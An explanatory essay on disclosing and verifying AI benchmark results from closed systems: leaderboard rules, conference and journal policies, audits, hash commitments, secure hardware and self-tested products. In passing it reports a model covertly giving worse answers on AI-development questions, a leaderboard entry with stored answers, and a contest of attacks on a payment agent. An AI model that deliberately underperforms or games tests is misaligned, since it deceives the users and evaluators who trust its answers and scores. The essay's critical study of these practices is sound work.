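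Anyone whose system doesn't qualify can apply to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which requires entries to be general-purpose and reproducible. ARC Prize reviews them lightly and does not confirm most scores. Seventeen of the 22 listed results come from public tasks. The descriptions are about a line long, for example "Coding agent that builds and verifies an executable Python world model", which is enough to distinguish one approach from another. Twenty of the entries also list a cost.

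The strictest terms apply to competitions with prize money. The ARC Prize 2026 competition offers $2 million. Before entrants receive official scores on the private tasks, they must publish their code under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. The test machines have no internet connection, so an entry can't call GPT or Claude. ARC Prize pays for methods that other researchers can build on, so a secret method wouldn't serve its purpose, even with a high score.

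| Track | Closed model | Private harness | Who runs the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, until November 2025 | Allowed | Allowed, later with traces | The entrant |
| SWE-bench Verified, submissions since then | Not explicitly ruled out | Excluded | The entrant |
| SWE-bench Verified, mini-SWE-agent view | Allowed | Excluded | SWE-bench's team |
| ARC Prize Verified | Allowed from large providers | Only a provider's memory features, labelled | ARC Prize |
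| ARC Prize community board | Allowed | Must be reproducible | Mostly the entrant |
| ARC Prize competition | Excluded | Excluded | The competition platform |

### NeurIPS and an industry conference

Leaderboards require a score, while conference papers require a contribution, such as a new method or finding. NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, asks authors to complete a checklist on reproducibility, transparency and ethics, and rejects papers without review if the checklist is missing. The 2025 version allows access to a closed model to be limited, for instance to registered users, but other researchers should still have "some path to reproducing or verifying the results". The word "verifying" matters to companies because it allows results that outsiders can confirm but not reproduce.

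NeurIPS encourages authors to submit code and asks them to explain if it won't run on its own. Its 2026 handbook lists dependence on libraries that are not free or open source as an acceptable reason, as long as these "do not include the algorithm that is claimed as the scientific contribution". Its examples are paid mathematical solvers, commercial simulators and MATLAB.

By this reasoning, a paper about Tally's planner could rely on a rented language model, because the authors don't claim to have invented the model. They could not use the exception to withhold the planner. A paper that only measured Tally against other products might withhold both, since its contribution would be the measurements. NeurIPS presents its list as possible reasons, so authors may offer others. The distinction is a good one because it ties what authors must show to what they claim credit for.

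NeurIPS enforces its checklist leniently. It tells reviewers that answering "no" to some questions is typically not grounds for rejection, and that they should reward authors for being open about limitations. It repeats the first point to reviewers in its Evaluations and Datasets track, which handles many benchmark papers. This leniency makes honest answers more likely, but authors can comply by admitting an omission without fixing it. NeurIPS also publishes the reviews of accepted papers, so readers can see whether a reviewer asked for a missing detail and how the authors replied.

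Reviewers must keep submitted code confidential and use it only for reviewing. A company could therefore let them inspect a private planner, though NeurIPS expects authors to provide public links once the paper is accepted. The handbook's ethics section is more flexible. Authors must supply enough information for others to reproduce the work, but they can do so by describing the code, among other ways.

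Industry venues tend to look for different evidence. The annual conference on Innovative Applications of Artificial Intelligence, for example, has a category for deployed systems. Its organizers ask how long people have used the system in production, what benefit it brought and how the developers maintain it. Tally's maker might have a strong paper for that audience without releasing any code. But a benchmark score in an industry paper should come with the same few facts as a score published anywhere else.

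### AlphaFold 3 in *Nature*

Journals have faced the same choice, most publicly over AlphaFold 3. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs built this system to predict the shapes that proteins form with other molecules, including drugs. *Nature* published the paper in May 2024 without the code. Readers got pseudocode, a step-by-step description of the algorithm that a computer can't run, and a free web server with a daily limit on predictions.

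More than 1,000 scientists signed an open letter objecting that they could neither test the system at scale nor build on it. Roland Dunbrack, an organizer of the letter who had reviewed the paper for *Nature*, said that he did not get access to the code despite asking repeatedly. Access to a closed system helps verify a claim only if it covers the cases the claim is about. The server accepted only a limited set of small molecules, so outsiders could try it on many proteins but could not check the accuracy claims for new drug-like molecules, which were among the paper's most valuable.

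*Nature*'s editors defended the decision in an editorial. They noted that private companies fund most of the world's research and leave much of it unpublished, and argued that journals should encourage those companies to submit their work to peer review. Within days, Google DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use within six months. It published the code that November, for non-commercial use only, and gave the weights to academic researchers on request.

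By then Baidu and the start-up Chai Discovery had already announced their own models based on the published description, so the pseudocode was evidently detailed enough for well-funded teams to build comparable systems. This supports the editors' view that the paper had scientific value without its code, but it also weakens the commercial case for secrecy, since withholding the code delayed competitors by only a few months. The reviewers' lack of access is harder to defend, because *Nature* could have made confidential access a condition of publication at little risk to the company.

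### What reporting standards ask for

Groups that write reporting standards can't reject anyone's work, but they can tell companies what a complete report looks like. The most relevant standard for withheld information is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Companies publish the results of these tests in the reports that accompany new models.

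STREAM consists of about 20 questions under six headings. Several need only a single fact, such as the number of test items, the exact version of the model or the number of runs. Others need a sentence or two, such as how the grading works and which safeguards were active. Authors have to report an average or maximum score with a measure of uncertainty, as well as results under alternative conditions, for example from ablations. They should also say what evidence would prove their conclusion wrong and whether anyone notably disagreed with it.

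Prompts, tools and the harness come under elicitation, which means everything the testers did to get the model to perform as well as it could. STREAM asks for "sufficient detail" about these, so a brief description may not be enough. A company that wants high scores when it advertises a product may prefer low ones when it tests for dangerous abilities. A weak prompt, a missing tool or a safeguard that made the model refuse the questions could make a dangerous model look safe. Readers therefore need enough detail to judge whether the testers really tried to get the model to perform well.

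Small changes to a familiar test also need explaining. McCaslin and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on its o3 model. OpenAI used a version of a laboratory-protocol benchmark with open-ended questions instead of multiple choice, and explained that this made the test harder and more realistic. If it had published the score under the benchmark's usual name without mentioning the change, readers would have compared it with scores from an easier test.

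McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving details that could help an attacker out of the public report, showing them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and printing a statement from that body. This is better than citing "security" without further explanation, as some recent papers do, because somebody without a stake in the result has seen what is missing. The exception is for information that would be dangerous to publish, so commercial secrets do not qualify merely because they are valuable, but a company could still use the same arrangement for a private prompt. McCaslin and colleagues accept that even a very detailed report may not allow replication when the model, the harness or the test is private, but they want readers to be able to understand and interpret the results.

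McCaslin and colleagues also review related proposals. Audit Cards record the context of an evaluation, such as the computing resources available and who reviewed the work. Foundation Model Transparency Reports would have developers publish their prompting methods and code as well as their scores, which is much more than most companies with a private harness would accept. Evaluation Disclosure Cards (EvalCards), which Dhar and colleagues proposed in 2025, are meant to make evaluations of language models in general easier to reproduce, understand and regulate.

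The most specific disclosure list for agents comes from Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*. They wrote it because they had found two SWE-bench Verified scores, about ten points apart, for nominally the same model, and couldn't tell after an afternoon of reading which one to cite. The two reports had used different harnesses, and the official harness had changed in the meantime.

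They propose a small file that software can produce automatically at the end of each run. It records the benchmark's version, the harness and its tools, the model, the date, the number of attempts per task (which the harness card leaves out), the cost and the failures. For the system prompt, authors may give either the text or a hash, a short code computed from the text that changes if any word changes. The hash doesn't reveal what the prompt says, but it lets a company prove later that a prompt it shows someone is the one it used in the test.

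### An audit of twelve papers

Moghadasi and Ghaderi used the same five headings to audit twelve well-known papers that introduced benchmarks. Eight of the benchmarks test agents, and four test language models on fixed questions. They scored each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 under each heading, based on what the paper and its public repository disclosed, and averaged these to get its overall score.

| Heading | Needed for full credit | Mean, agent papers | Mean, static papers |
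|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version, number of tasks, grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | Version, prompt or its hash, tools, stopping rule, exact test environment | 0.44 | not applicable |
| Inference settings | How the model chooses its words, attempts per task | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, dollars or time | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures | Named categories with counts, linked to tasks | 0.31 | 0.62 |
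| Overall | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers reported what it cost to run the agents. None received full credit for its harness, mostly because the papers did not identify the exact software environment. Some gave a label, which can later point to different software, instead of a digest, a hash of the whole environment that keeps identifying the same software. AgentBench scored highest of the agent papers, at 0.70. The original SWE-bench paper scored 0.20, partly because it tested models directly and had no agent harness to describe.

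Moghadasi and Ghaderi present the audit as a pilot. A single auditor scored each paper once, and judged two of them largely from their abstracts and repositories because automatic conversion of the papers to web pages had failed. Moghadasi and Ghaderi think a second auditor might reasonably change two or three marks. A half-point change under one heading would matter for a single paper, moving its score by 0.1, but three such changes in the same direction would move the agent average by less than 0.04.

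Inconsistent marking may be a bigger problem for the comparison between the two groups. The auditor gave the static paper that introduced MBPP, a programming test, full credit for cost because it reported the computing used for training. The SWE-bench paper also reported training compute but got no credit because it didn't give the cost of running the test. If the auditor had treated MBPP the same way, the static average would have been 0.59 instead of 0.66, which would make the gap between the groups smaller but still large.

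The harness heading, which applies only to agents, slightly raises the agent papers' average, which would fall from 0.38 to 0.36 without it. This follows from Moghadasi and Ghaderi's own figures, although they suggest that the heading lowers the average. The agent papers did worse than the static papers mainly on identity, cost and failures, which any author could report.

All twelve papers introduced benchmarks, so the audit does not measure how companies report the results of closed products. But it suggests that secrecy isn't the main reason for poor disclosure, since these authors generally had no product to protect. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements, and they blame the lack of a template for the missing information. ARC Prize's community board provides some evidence for this, since it has a cost column and nearly every entrant filled it in.

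A closed system could score well under the same rules, because most of what this list asks for isn't secret. If Tally's maker reported everything under four of the headings and gave only a partial account of the harness, Tally would score (1 + 0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1)/5 = 0.9 without any published code, well above every agent paper in the audit. If the maker could not name the model, Tally would presumably lose another half point under inference settings and score 0.8. Every heading has equal weight, so a score of 0.9 doesn't guarantee that the omission is harmless.

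### Excluding closed systems or admitting them

The best argument for excluding closed systems is that science advances when people can build on each other's work, as SWE-bench entrants have often done. They have repeatedly extended Agentless, an open program for fixing bugs. Some simplified it, some added better ways to find the faulty code, and others used it to test newly trained models. One person working alone built on another open system to test a published idea about teams of agents. A closed entry gives later entrants a score to beat and, at best, some hints from its traces.

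Closed entries also create work for maintainers, who often run leaderboards for free. They have to decide whether to trust a system they can't inspect, and that trust can be misplaced, as it was with the stored answers in OB-1 on Terminal-Bench. Meanwhile, the company gets publicity from the maintainers' reputation. Maintainers have no duty to provide that publicity, and those with little time can reasonably accept only open systems.

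But excluding closed systems makes a leaderboard a worse guide to what AI can do, because many of the best systems are closed, and those are often the ones people use. Companies that can't enter will still publish scores in their own announcements, where nobody requires traces, a common test version or a label for the harness. The restricted board becomes more trustworthy, but readers who want to know about commercial products have to rely on worse evidence. A company can also keep details of its product secret and still get an official result. Database companies have done this for decades by having independent auditors check their benchmark tests.

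Although many people worry that conditions will drive companies away, Martinez and Franch's data give some reason to think that modest ones would deter few entrants. Companies did not have to name a model to enter Verified, yet 115 of the 133 entries did. Requiring it would have kept out at most 18 entries, and probably fewer, since some of those entrants would have complied. Martinez and Franch do describe a trade-off between transparency and participation, and suggest that light requirements may help explain why so many companies entered Verified. They offer this only as one possible interpretation and have no comparable leaderboard with stricter rules to test it against.

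Organizers should decide whether to admit closed systems based on how they want the results to be used. A prize for methods that others can reuse should require code, as ARC Prize's does. A conference paper that claims credit for a new component should describe that component well enough for others to try it. A leaderboard meant to show buyers and policymakers how well systems perform has good reason to admit closed ones, if it clearly separates them from open ones and from results that the maintainers have checked.

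The maintainers of such a board could reasonably require a form and a set of traces. On the form, entrants would give the facts that any score claim needs, from the test version to the number of attempts, plus the cost and how many versions of their system they had tried on the test. They would also name each model or state explicitly that they are withholding the name. An entrant could complete the form in an afternoon without disclosing any prompts or code. Traces are more sensitive, so a company that can't publish them could show them to the maintainers in confidence and have its entry labeled accordingly. The maintainers lose little by turning away a company that refuses to complete the form, because readers could not have interpreted its score.

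## Checking results without publishing the system

A company can keep its system private and still let a leaderboard's maintainers check its result by showing them its traces in confidence. There are several other methods, which differ in what they reveal and to whom, but no method confirms everything a reader might want to know.

| Method | Who learns what | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
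|---|---|---|---|
| Outside run | The tester sees the answers, the company sees the questions | The product gave those answers on that date | What produced them, and whether the company practised on similar tasks |
| Confidential audit | The auditor sees the private setup, readers see a report | The company ran the system it describes | Whatever the auditor did not examine |
| Hash commitment | Readers see a short code, an auditor may later see the files | The files have not changed since the company published the code | Whether those files produced the score, and what is in them |
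| Secure hardware | Readers see a signed fingerprint of the software | That software ran on that machine | What the software does, and what other servers sent it |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Readers see the input, the output and a proof | A fixed model computes that output from that input | How the developer trained the model |
| Released records | Readers see the developer's own data | The published totals follow from the data | Whether the data are complete and true |

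### Outside runs

The simplest way to check Tally, the accounts agent, would be for someone with no stake in it to buy access, write new questions and count the right answers. Such checks are rare. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 102,000 published results and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their figures differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Different settings may explain many of these disagreements, so a second score has little use without a record of what the second tester ran.

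In *IB²*, Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026) keep an unusually full record of their tests of eleven systems on 128 private tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, charts, tools and databases. They work at Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses. Besides the model's name, they record its serving route, which includes the provider whose servers run it. Many providers can sell access to the same published weights, and each sets its own limits on what a customer can send and receive.

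A provider's limits can matter more than the choice of model. Qwen3.6-27B scored 26.12 out of 100 through DeepInfra, 62.25 through CoreWeave and 68.27 through a third provider. DeepInfra rejected requests with more than four images, and the test can require thirteen. CoreWeave advertised replies of up to 262,144 tokens but cut them off at 32,768. Each score comes from a single run, so chance may explain the six-point gap between CoreWeave and the third provider, but it is unlikely to explain the 36-point gap between DeepInfra and CoreWeave. A tester who recorded only the model's name, and not the provider, would have attributed the effect of DeepInfra's image limit to the model.

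The tester's own software also affects the score. Before sending tasks to a provider, Stenstrom and colleagues run ten checks to find out whether it can handle them. One GLM system passed all ten, then scored 5 out of 100 on tool use because 17 of its 18 answers wrapped the required data in ordinary prose, which the strict scorer rejected. They advise readers with more tolerant software to treat that score as a lower bound. An outside tester therefore has to disclose as much about the scorer and settings as a developer would.

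A provider's contract may prohibit outside runs. Stenstrom and colleagues reviewed the public terms of every provider they had used and found no explicit ban on publishing comparative results, except from the third provider for Qwen3.6-27B, which prohibits benchmarking. They call it "Provider P", publish none of its raw output and would name it only with written permission. They acknowledge that outsiders cannot reproduce this row of their results even in principle. Leaving out the name may not satisfy the terms, since they prohibit the testing itself. Provider P also had the highest of the three scores, so the ban kept its name off a favourable result.

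A tester may not even know which model answered. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it screened every prompt for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. As *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* explains, Anthropic's own apps passed flagged prompts to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and recorded the switch in a separate log, while its API refused them unless the tester had turned on the same fallback. Vals AI, an independent evaluator, published scores with and without the fallback. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% (second place) with the fallback and 55.56% (94th) when refusals counted as failures. On Vals AI's overall index, the difference was only 0.22 points.

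Both scores are accurate for some customers, so the tester needs to state which setting applied. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tested the model before its launch, named Opus 4.8 as the fallback beside its score. A silent change would have been much harder to report. Anthropic had also announced that the model would covertly give worse answers to some questions about AI development, such as the design of machine-learning chips. A tester asking about chip design could not have known whether a bad answer was deliberate or reflected a lack of ability. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, criticised the policy and later noted that Anthropic had dropped it after an outcry from researchers.

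### A tester with secrets of its own

To test a hosted model, ARC Prize has to send its semi-private puzzles to the model's owner. Providers agree not to retain the puzzles, but ARC Prize acknowledges that some may still leak, and it plans to replace them with a new version of the benchmark about once a year. It also tracks the gap between scores on public and semi-private puzzles, since a shrinking gap can mean that the semi-private ones have leaked.

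Fable 5's terms conflicted with the agreement not to retain puzzles. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company keeps all prompts to and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days on every platform. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 and said it would post results if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

Both organisations had a good reason for their position. Anthropic argues that some attacks become visible only across many requests, for example when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work. By default, none of its staff can read the stored data. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged material, and a log that they cannot alter records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law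 requires Anthropic to keep it. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic also says it does not train on the data, but Microsoft still removed Fable 5 from an internal tool because of Microsoft's own zero-retention rule.

ARC Prize had no way to verify Anthropic's safeguards, and a leak would have damaged the benchmark for every other company's models too. ARC Prize also can't fully verify that a provider is honouring a zero-retention agreement, but if it is, there is no stored copy to leak. Exempting a known tester would probably have created little risk for Anthropic, because grids of coloured cells can't plausibly be used to plan a cyberattack.

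ARC Prize has tested Anthropic's models since then. In July it published Opus 5's scores in *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and by November it had listed Fable 5.2. Opus 5 may have fallen outside the 30-day rule, but Fable 5.2 is a successor to the model in dispute, so the two organisations presumably agreed on terms.

Keeping puzzles secret stops a company from storing the answers, but not from practising on similar puzzles. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public, and could have trained it on games of the same kind. Anthropic has not explained the model's record score of 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Fable 5. The two tests may reward different skills, so the tie doesn't establish that Anthropic targeted ARC-AGI-3. Still, a second private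 test by a different author can help check whether a gain is general.

### Confidential audits and bans on publication

In a confidential audit, a company opens its system to someone who agrees to keep the details secret and report what they checked. Database companies have a well-established system for such audits. The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), an industry body founded in 1988, certifies auditors, and a company that wants an official score hires one. The company also publishes a full disclosure report covering the hardware, software versions, settings and price. Competitors then have 60 days to challenge the result. In November 2021, Databricks announced a record on one of these tests, TPC-DS, using an engine whose source code it did not publish.

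A 2025 report from the Linked Data Benchmark Council, LDBC (2025), describes an audit of GraphScope Flex, a graph database from Alibaba Cloud. The auditor validated the query implementations against reference answers from another database, Neo4j. The auditor also tested whether GraphScope Flex handled simultaneous changes correctly and checked its configuration against the benchmark's rules. The auditor, the head of the benchmark's task force and a company representative all signed the report. GraphScope Flex's engine is open source, but an auditor could take the same steps with a closed one by inspecting it in confidence.

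On the largest dataset, the database completed 80,511 operations per second, with 95.71% of queries on time against a required 95%. The report includes these figures, the machine type, the three-year cost, the configuration files and the date customers could first get the tested version. It also lists what the auditor could not determine, such as the type of memory as reported by the machine. The database measured its own loading times, so the auditor read the relevant source code to check the measurement. The report also states that the database used no additional indexes or precomputed properties. This resembles the claim of "no task-specific rules" in AI papers, but readers have better reason to believe it because an auditor examined the system.

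An auditor could check Tally in much the same way, by installing the public build, watching the maker run the 100 questions once, and comparing the score with the published 71%. They would also search the prompts and stored files for text from the benchmark, and check the maker's logs for earlier runs on the same questions. The published report could give the date, the models, the number of attempts and the cost, and state that the auditor found no benchmark text in the 900-word prompt. Competitors would learn almost nothing about how the prompt works.

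Tuning is harder to audit in AI than in databases. A database benchmark mostly measures speed, and the auditor can confirm that the answers are right, so a company can adjust its settings to the published queries without making the result meaningless. An AI benchmark usually measures whether the system can find the right answers, and an auditor who reads a general-looking rule in a prompt cannot tell whether somebody wrote it after studying the test. Even database auditors have had trouble with tuning. In 1993 the Standish Group, a research firm, accused Oracle of adding a feature solely to raise its database's score on a TPC test. Oracle replied that it had followed the rules as written, and the TPC later banned features made only for benchmarks.

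The auditor's independence is also limited, because the company usually pays for the audit, as it does with financial accounts, and an auditor who is too strict may lose business. Certification and the right of competitors to challenge a result reduce this problem, but most AI benchmarks have neither.

Database companies also developed the best-known ban on publishing benchmarks. In the early 1980s David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, published tests in which Oracle's database did badly. Oracle then changed its licence to forbid customers from publishing benchmark results without its permission, and several competitors copied the term. People still call such terms DeWitt clauses. Vendors defend them by arguing that outsiders often set up products badly and publish unfair scores. This does happen, as it did in AI with DeepInfra's image limit and the strict scorer,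 but a vendor can respond by publishing better settings. A company that advertises its own scores and forbids everyone else to publish theirs leaves readers with only the evidence that suits it. Databricks dropped its clause in the same month as its record.

AI companies have begun to give outside reviewers access to redacted material. In October 2025 Anthropic published a redacted report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work, and METR, an evaluation organisation, reviewed it with access to material that the public did not get. STREAM recommends a similar arrangement for dangerous details. For a benchmark paper, the reviewer would have to state that nothing in the withheld prompt and settings made the published claim misleading. Such a review covers only what the company supplies, and the reviewer does not watch the test being run.

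### Hash commitments

Moghadasi and Ghaderi let authors publish a hash of the prompt in place of its text. A hash commitment does the same for the whole system, before the test begins. For Tally it would work like this:

1. The maker puts its code, prompts, settings and the exact names of its rented models into one archive, along with a long random number.
2. It runs the archive through SHA-256, a public function that turns any file into a code of 64 characters, and publishes the code.
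3. The tester then releases new questions, and the maker runs Tally on them.
4. An auditor later receives the archive in confidence, computes the code again and compares the two.

If the codes match, the archive is the one from step 1, because nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 code. The random number keeps outsiders from guessing the contents. Without it, a file with ten settings and ten possible values for each would have only 10¹⁰ versions, and a competitor with a good graphics card could try them all in seconds. The maker can also hash each file separately and then hash the list of codes, which lets it show the auditor the prompt without revealing the source code.

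Making the commitment takes almost no effort, but it does not prove that the archive produced the score. The maker could commit to one version and run another. It could also publish 20 commitments in different places, run all 20 versions and open only the commitment for the version that scored best. A tester can prevent this selection by accepting a single commitment before each test. The archive identifies the rented models only by name, so their owner could change them without changing the archived code.

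Testers can also commit to their tasks and answer key before an evaluation. Stenstrom and colleagues hash both with SHA-256 and include the hash in each published run plan, so a later change would be detectable. This protects the tested companies from a tester who adjusts the key after seeing the answers. Readers still can't check whether the original key was correct, and Stenstrom and colleagues admit that their safeguards don't fully answer that objection.

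### Secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs

Secure hardware can provide evidence that the archived program produced the score. Some processors can run a program in a protected area designed to stop even the machine's owner from reading or changing it. The processor computes a hash of the program and signs it with a key the manufacturer built in. Anyone can then check the signature and compare the hash with the one Tally's maker published before the test.

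The protection adds little computing time. In 2024 Jianwei Zhu and colleagues tested it on Nvidia's H100, an AI processor, and found that it slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7% and large models hardly at all. Whether readers can trust the protection is a bigger problem. In October 2025 researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract signing keys from secure processors made by Intel and AMD. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a company testing its own product has. A sceptical reader would therefore want someone other than the company to host the machine.

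This hardware could also help when both sides have secrets. *Attestable Audits* (2025), by Christoph Schnabl and colleagues, describes a prototype, tested on Meta's Llama 3.1, that runs a model and a benchmark together in a protected area so that the model's owner does not see the questions and the tester does not see the weights. Such a system could have met ARC Prize's main concern about Fable 5, but Anthropic would have had to run its model inside the protected area and give up the monitoring it wanted the data for.

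For Tally, the protected area would contain only the harness, because the models run on another firm's servers, which the signature does not cover. Readers could confirm that the right harness had sent the requests, but not which model had answered them, unless the supplier also used secure hardware.

To use a zero-knowledge proof, the model's owner first commits to its weights. For a given input and output, the owner then produces a mathematical proof that the committed weights generate that output from that input. Anyone can check the proof quickly without having to trust a processor, and it reveals nothing else about the weights.

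Producing these proofs is slow. zkLLM, a system that Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang presented in 2024, takes up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, although the proof itself is smaller than 200 kilobytes. Suppose Tally makes 12 model calls per run and three runs per question. Its 100 questions would need 3,600 proofs, which would take more than five weeks if produced one after another at 15 minutes each. Newer methods are probably faster, but leading commercial models are also much larger and process longer texts. Tally's maker could not produce the proofs anyway, because it does not have the weights.

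None of these three techniques would catch a system with the answers built in. Suppose Tally's archive contained the benchmark's answer key and a rule to look up each question. Tally would score 100%, and the hash would match, the processor would sign the program, and a proof would correctly confirm each calculation. The checks would also pass if the maker tried hundreds of prompts on the test and committed to the best one, since everything it committed to would be genuine.

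It is safer for the tester to write the questions after the maker has published its commitment, because the archive then can't contain the answers and the maker can't have tuned its prompts on the questions. A supplier could still change a rented model in the meantime, and the maker could have practised on similar questions. But the remaining advantage would be closer to real skill at that kind of task, which is what customers are paying for.

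### Developers who test their own products

Most companies will continue to test their own products, and they report the results poorly. For results that both a developer and an outsider had reported, Reuel and colleagues found that the outsiders had filled in 16.6% of the basic fields needed to reproduce them, while the developers had filled in none. In 2026, two founders did much better by disclosing their interest and releasing enough for others to test part of their claims.

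*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) evaluates a product that checks each payment an AI agent requests against a set of rules before the money moves. The product is made by APort Technologies, which Uchibeke founded. Participants in a public contest with a $6,500 prize pool wrote 4,371 attacks on a simulated bank's payment agent, and Uchibeke replayed them against 14 models. At the three levels where the rules allowed some recipients and forbade others, agents without the check paid a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs, and agents with the check did so in none of 69,297 runs.

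Uchibeke describes this as a conflict of interest and has released the records of all 225,964 completed runs, the rules, the scoring code and a script that recomputes the results. Uchibeke withheld the attack software, the prompts for the models that judged the transcripts, and the signing keys, explaining that a working attack kit carries more risk than the text of the attacks. The terms of Z.ai, the developer of one model, also prevented the release of some transcripts, so a recount of successful payments at those three levels will give 34 fewer than the paper reports. The counts of forbidden payments are unaffected.

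This is a good example of how to describe missing data, apart from one contradiction. Uchibeke says outsiders cannot recompute how often the two judging models agreed, but later lists that agreement among the figures outsiders can check. The error matters little because the main result comes from recorded payments, not from the judging models.

The released material also helps readers see that the zero proves little. The check refuses recipients who are not on an approved list, and the main outcome counts payments to recipients who are not on that list, so the result was almost certain to be zero if the software worked at all. It is still useful confirmation that the check worked in the 148 cases where it refused a forbidden recipient. But every request in the test came from an attack, so a buyer cannot learn from the result how often the check would block a legitimate payment. Even an honest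 founder can choose a measure on which the product can hardly fail, and readers cannot correct for that choice by recomputing the numbers.

*Spend Classification Without Leakage* (Gupta, 2026) reports on SpendSide, a product that sorts companies' purchases into categories. Gupta founded the company that makes SpendSide. The paper has a private part and a public benchmark built from 1.26 million purchases by the states of California and Washington. Gupta released the code and every results file for the benchmark. Two simple methods chose the right category for 31.9% and 34.8% of the California purchases whose descriptions did not appear in the training data.

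The private part compares those figures with SpendSide's performance at three organisations. Reviewers there accepted 351 of 1,084 suggestions (32.4%) for items that the product could not match to earlier records. Gupta cannot release these data and states that no independent party checked them. Gupta also discloses more than most, adding that the three organisations paid nothing for the product, that there was no co-author to catch mistakes, and that acceptance rates at the individual organisations differed by about nine percentage points.

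Gupta argues that a number between the two benchmark estimates is more believable because an interested party would have produced one above both. This would be convincing if the paper's purpose were to advertise SpendSide's accuracy. But Gupta also built the benchmark and uses the match to argue that it predicts performance in real use, and a number between the estimates is the ideal result for that argument. There is no sign that Gupta adjusted anything, and the paper calls the match corroboration, not validation. An employee at each organisation could have counted the accepted suggestions and signed the total, which would have provided an independent check on the private results without releasing any purchase records.

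Testers who leave their own products out of a comparison can still have an interest in it. Iterate.ai did not enter a system in its IB² benchmark, but several of the eleven systems it ranked belong to competitors, and it built the test while developing its own products. Stenstrom and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out their own system does not remove this bias. They paid the full $245.99 to run the models and accepted no free credits, but they gave none of the ranked companies a chance to respond before publication. ARC Prize accepts donations and computing credits from AI companies whose models it tests. It names the donors, does not let them delay a result, and requires staff with a personal interest in a company to stay out of decisions about that company's tests.
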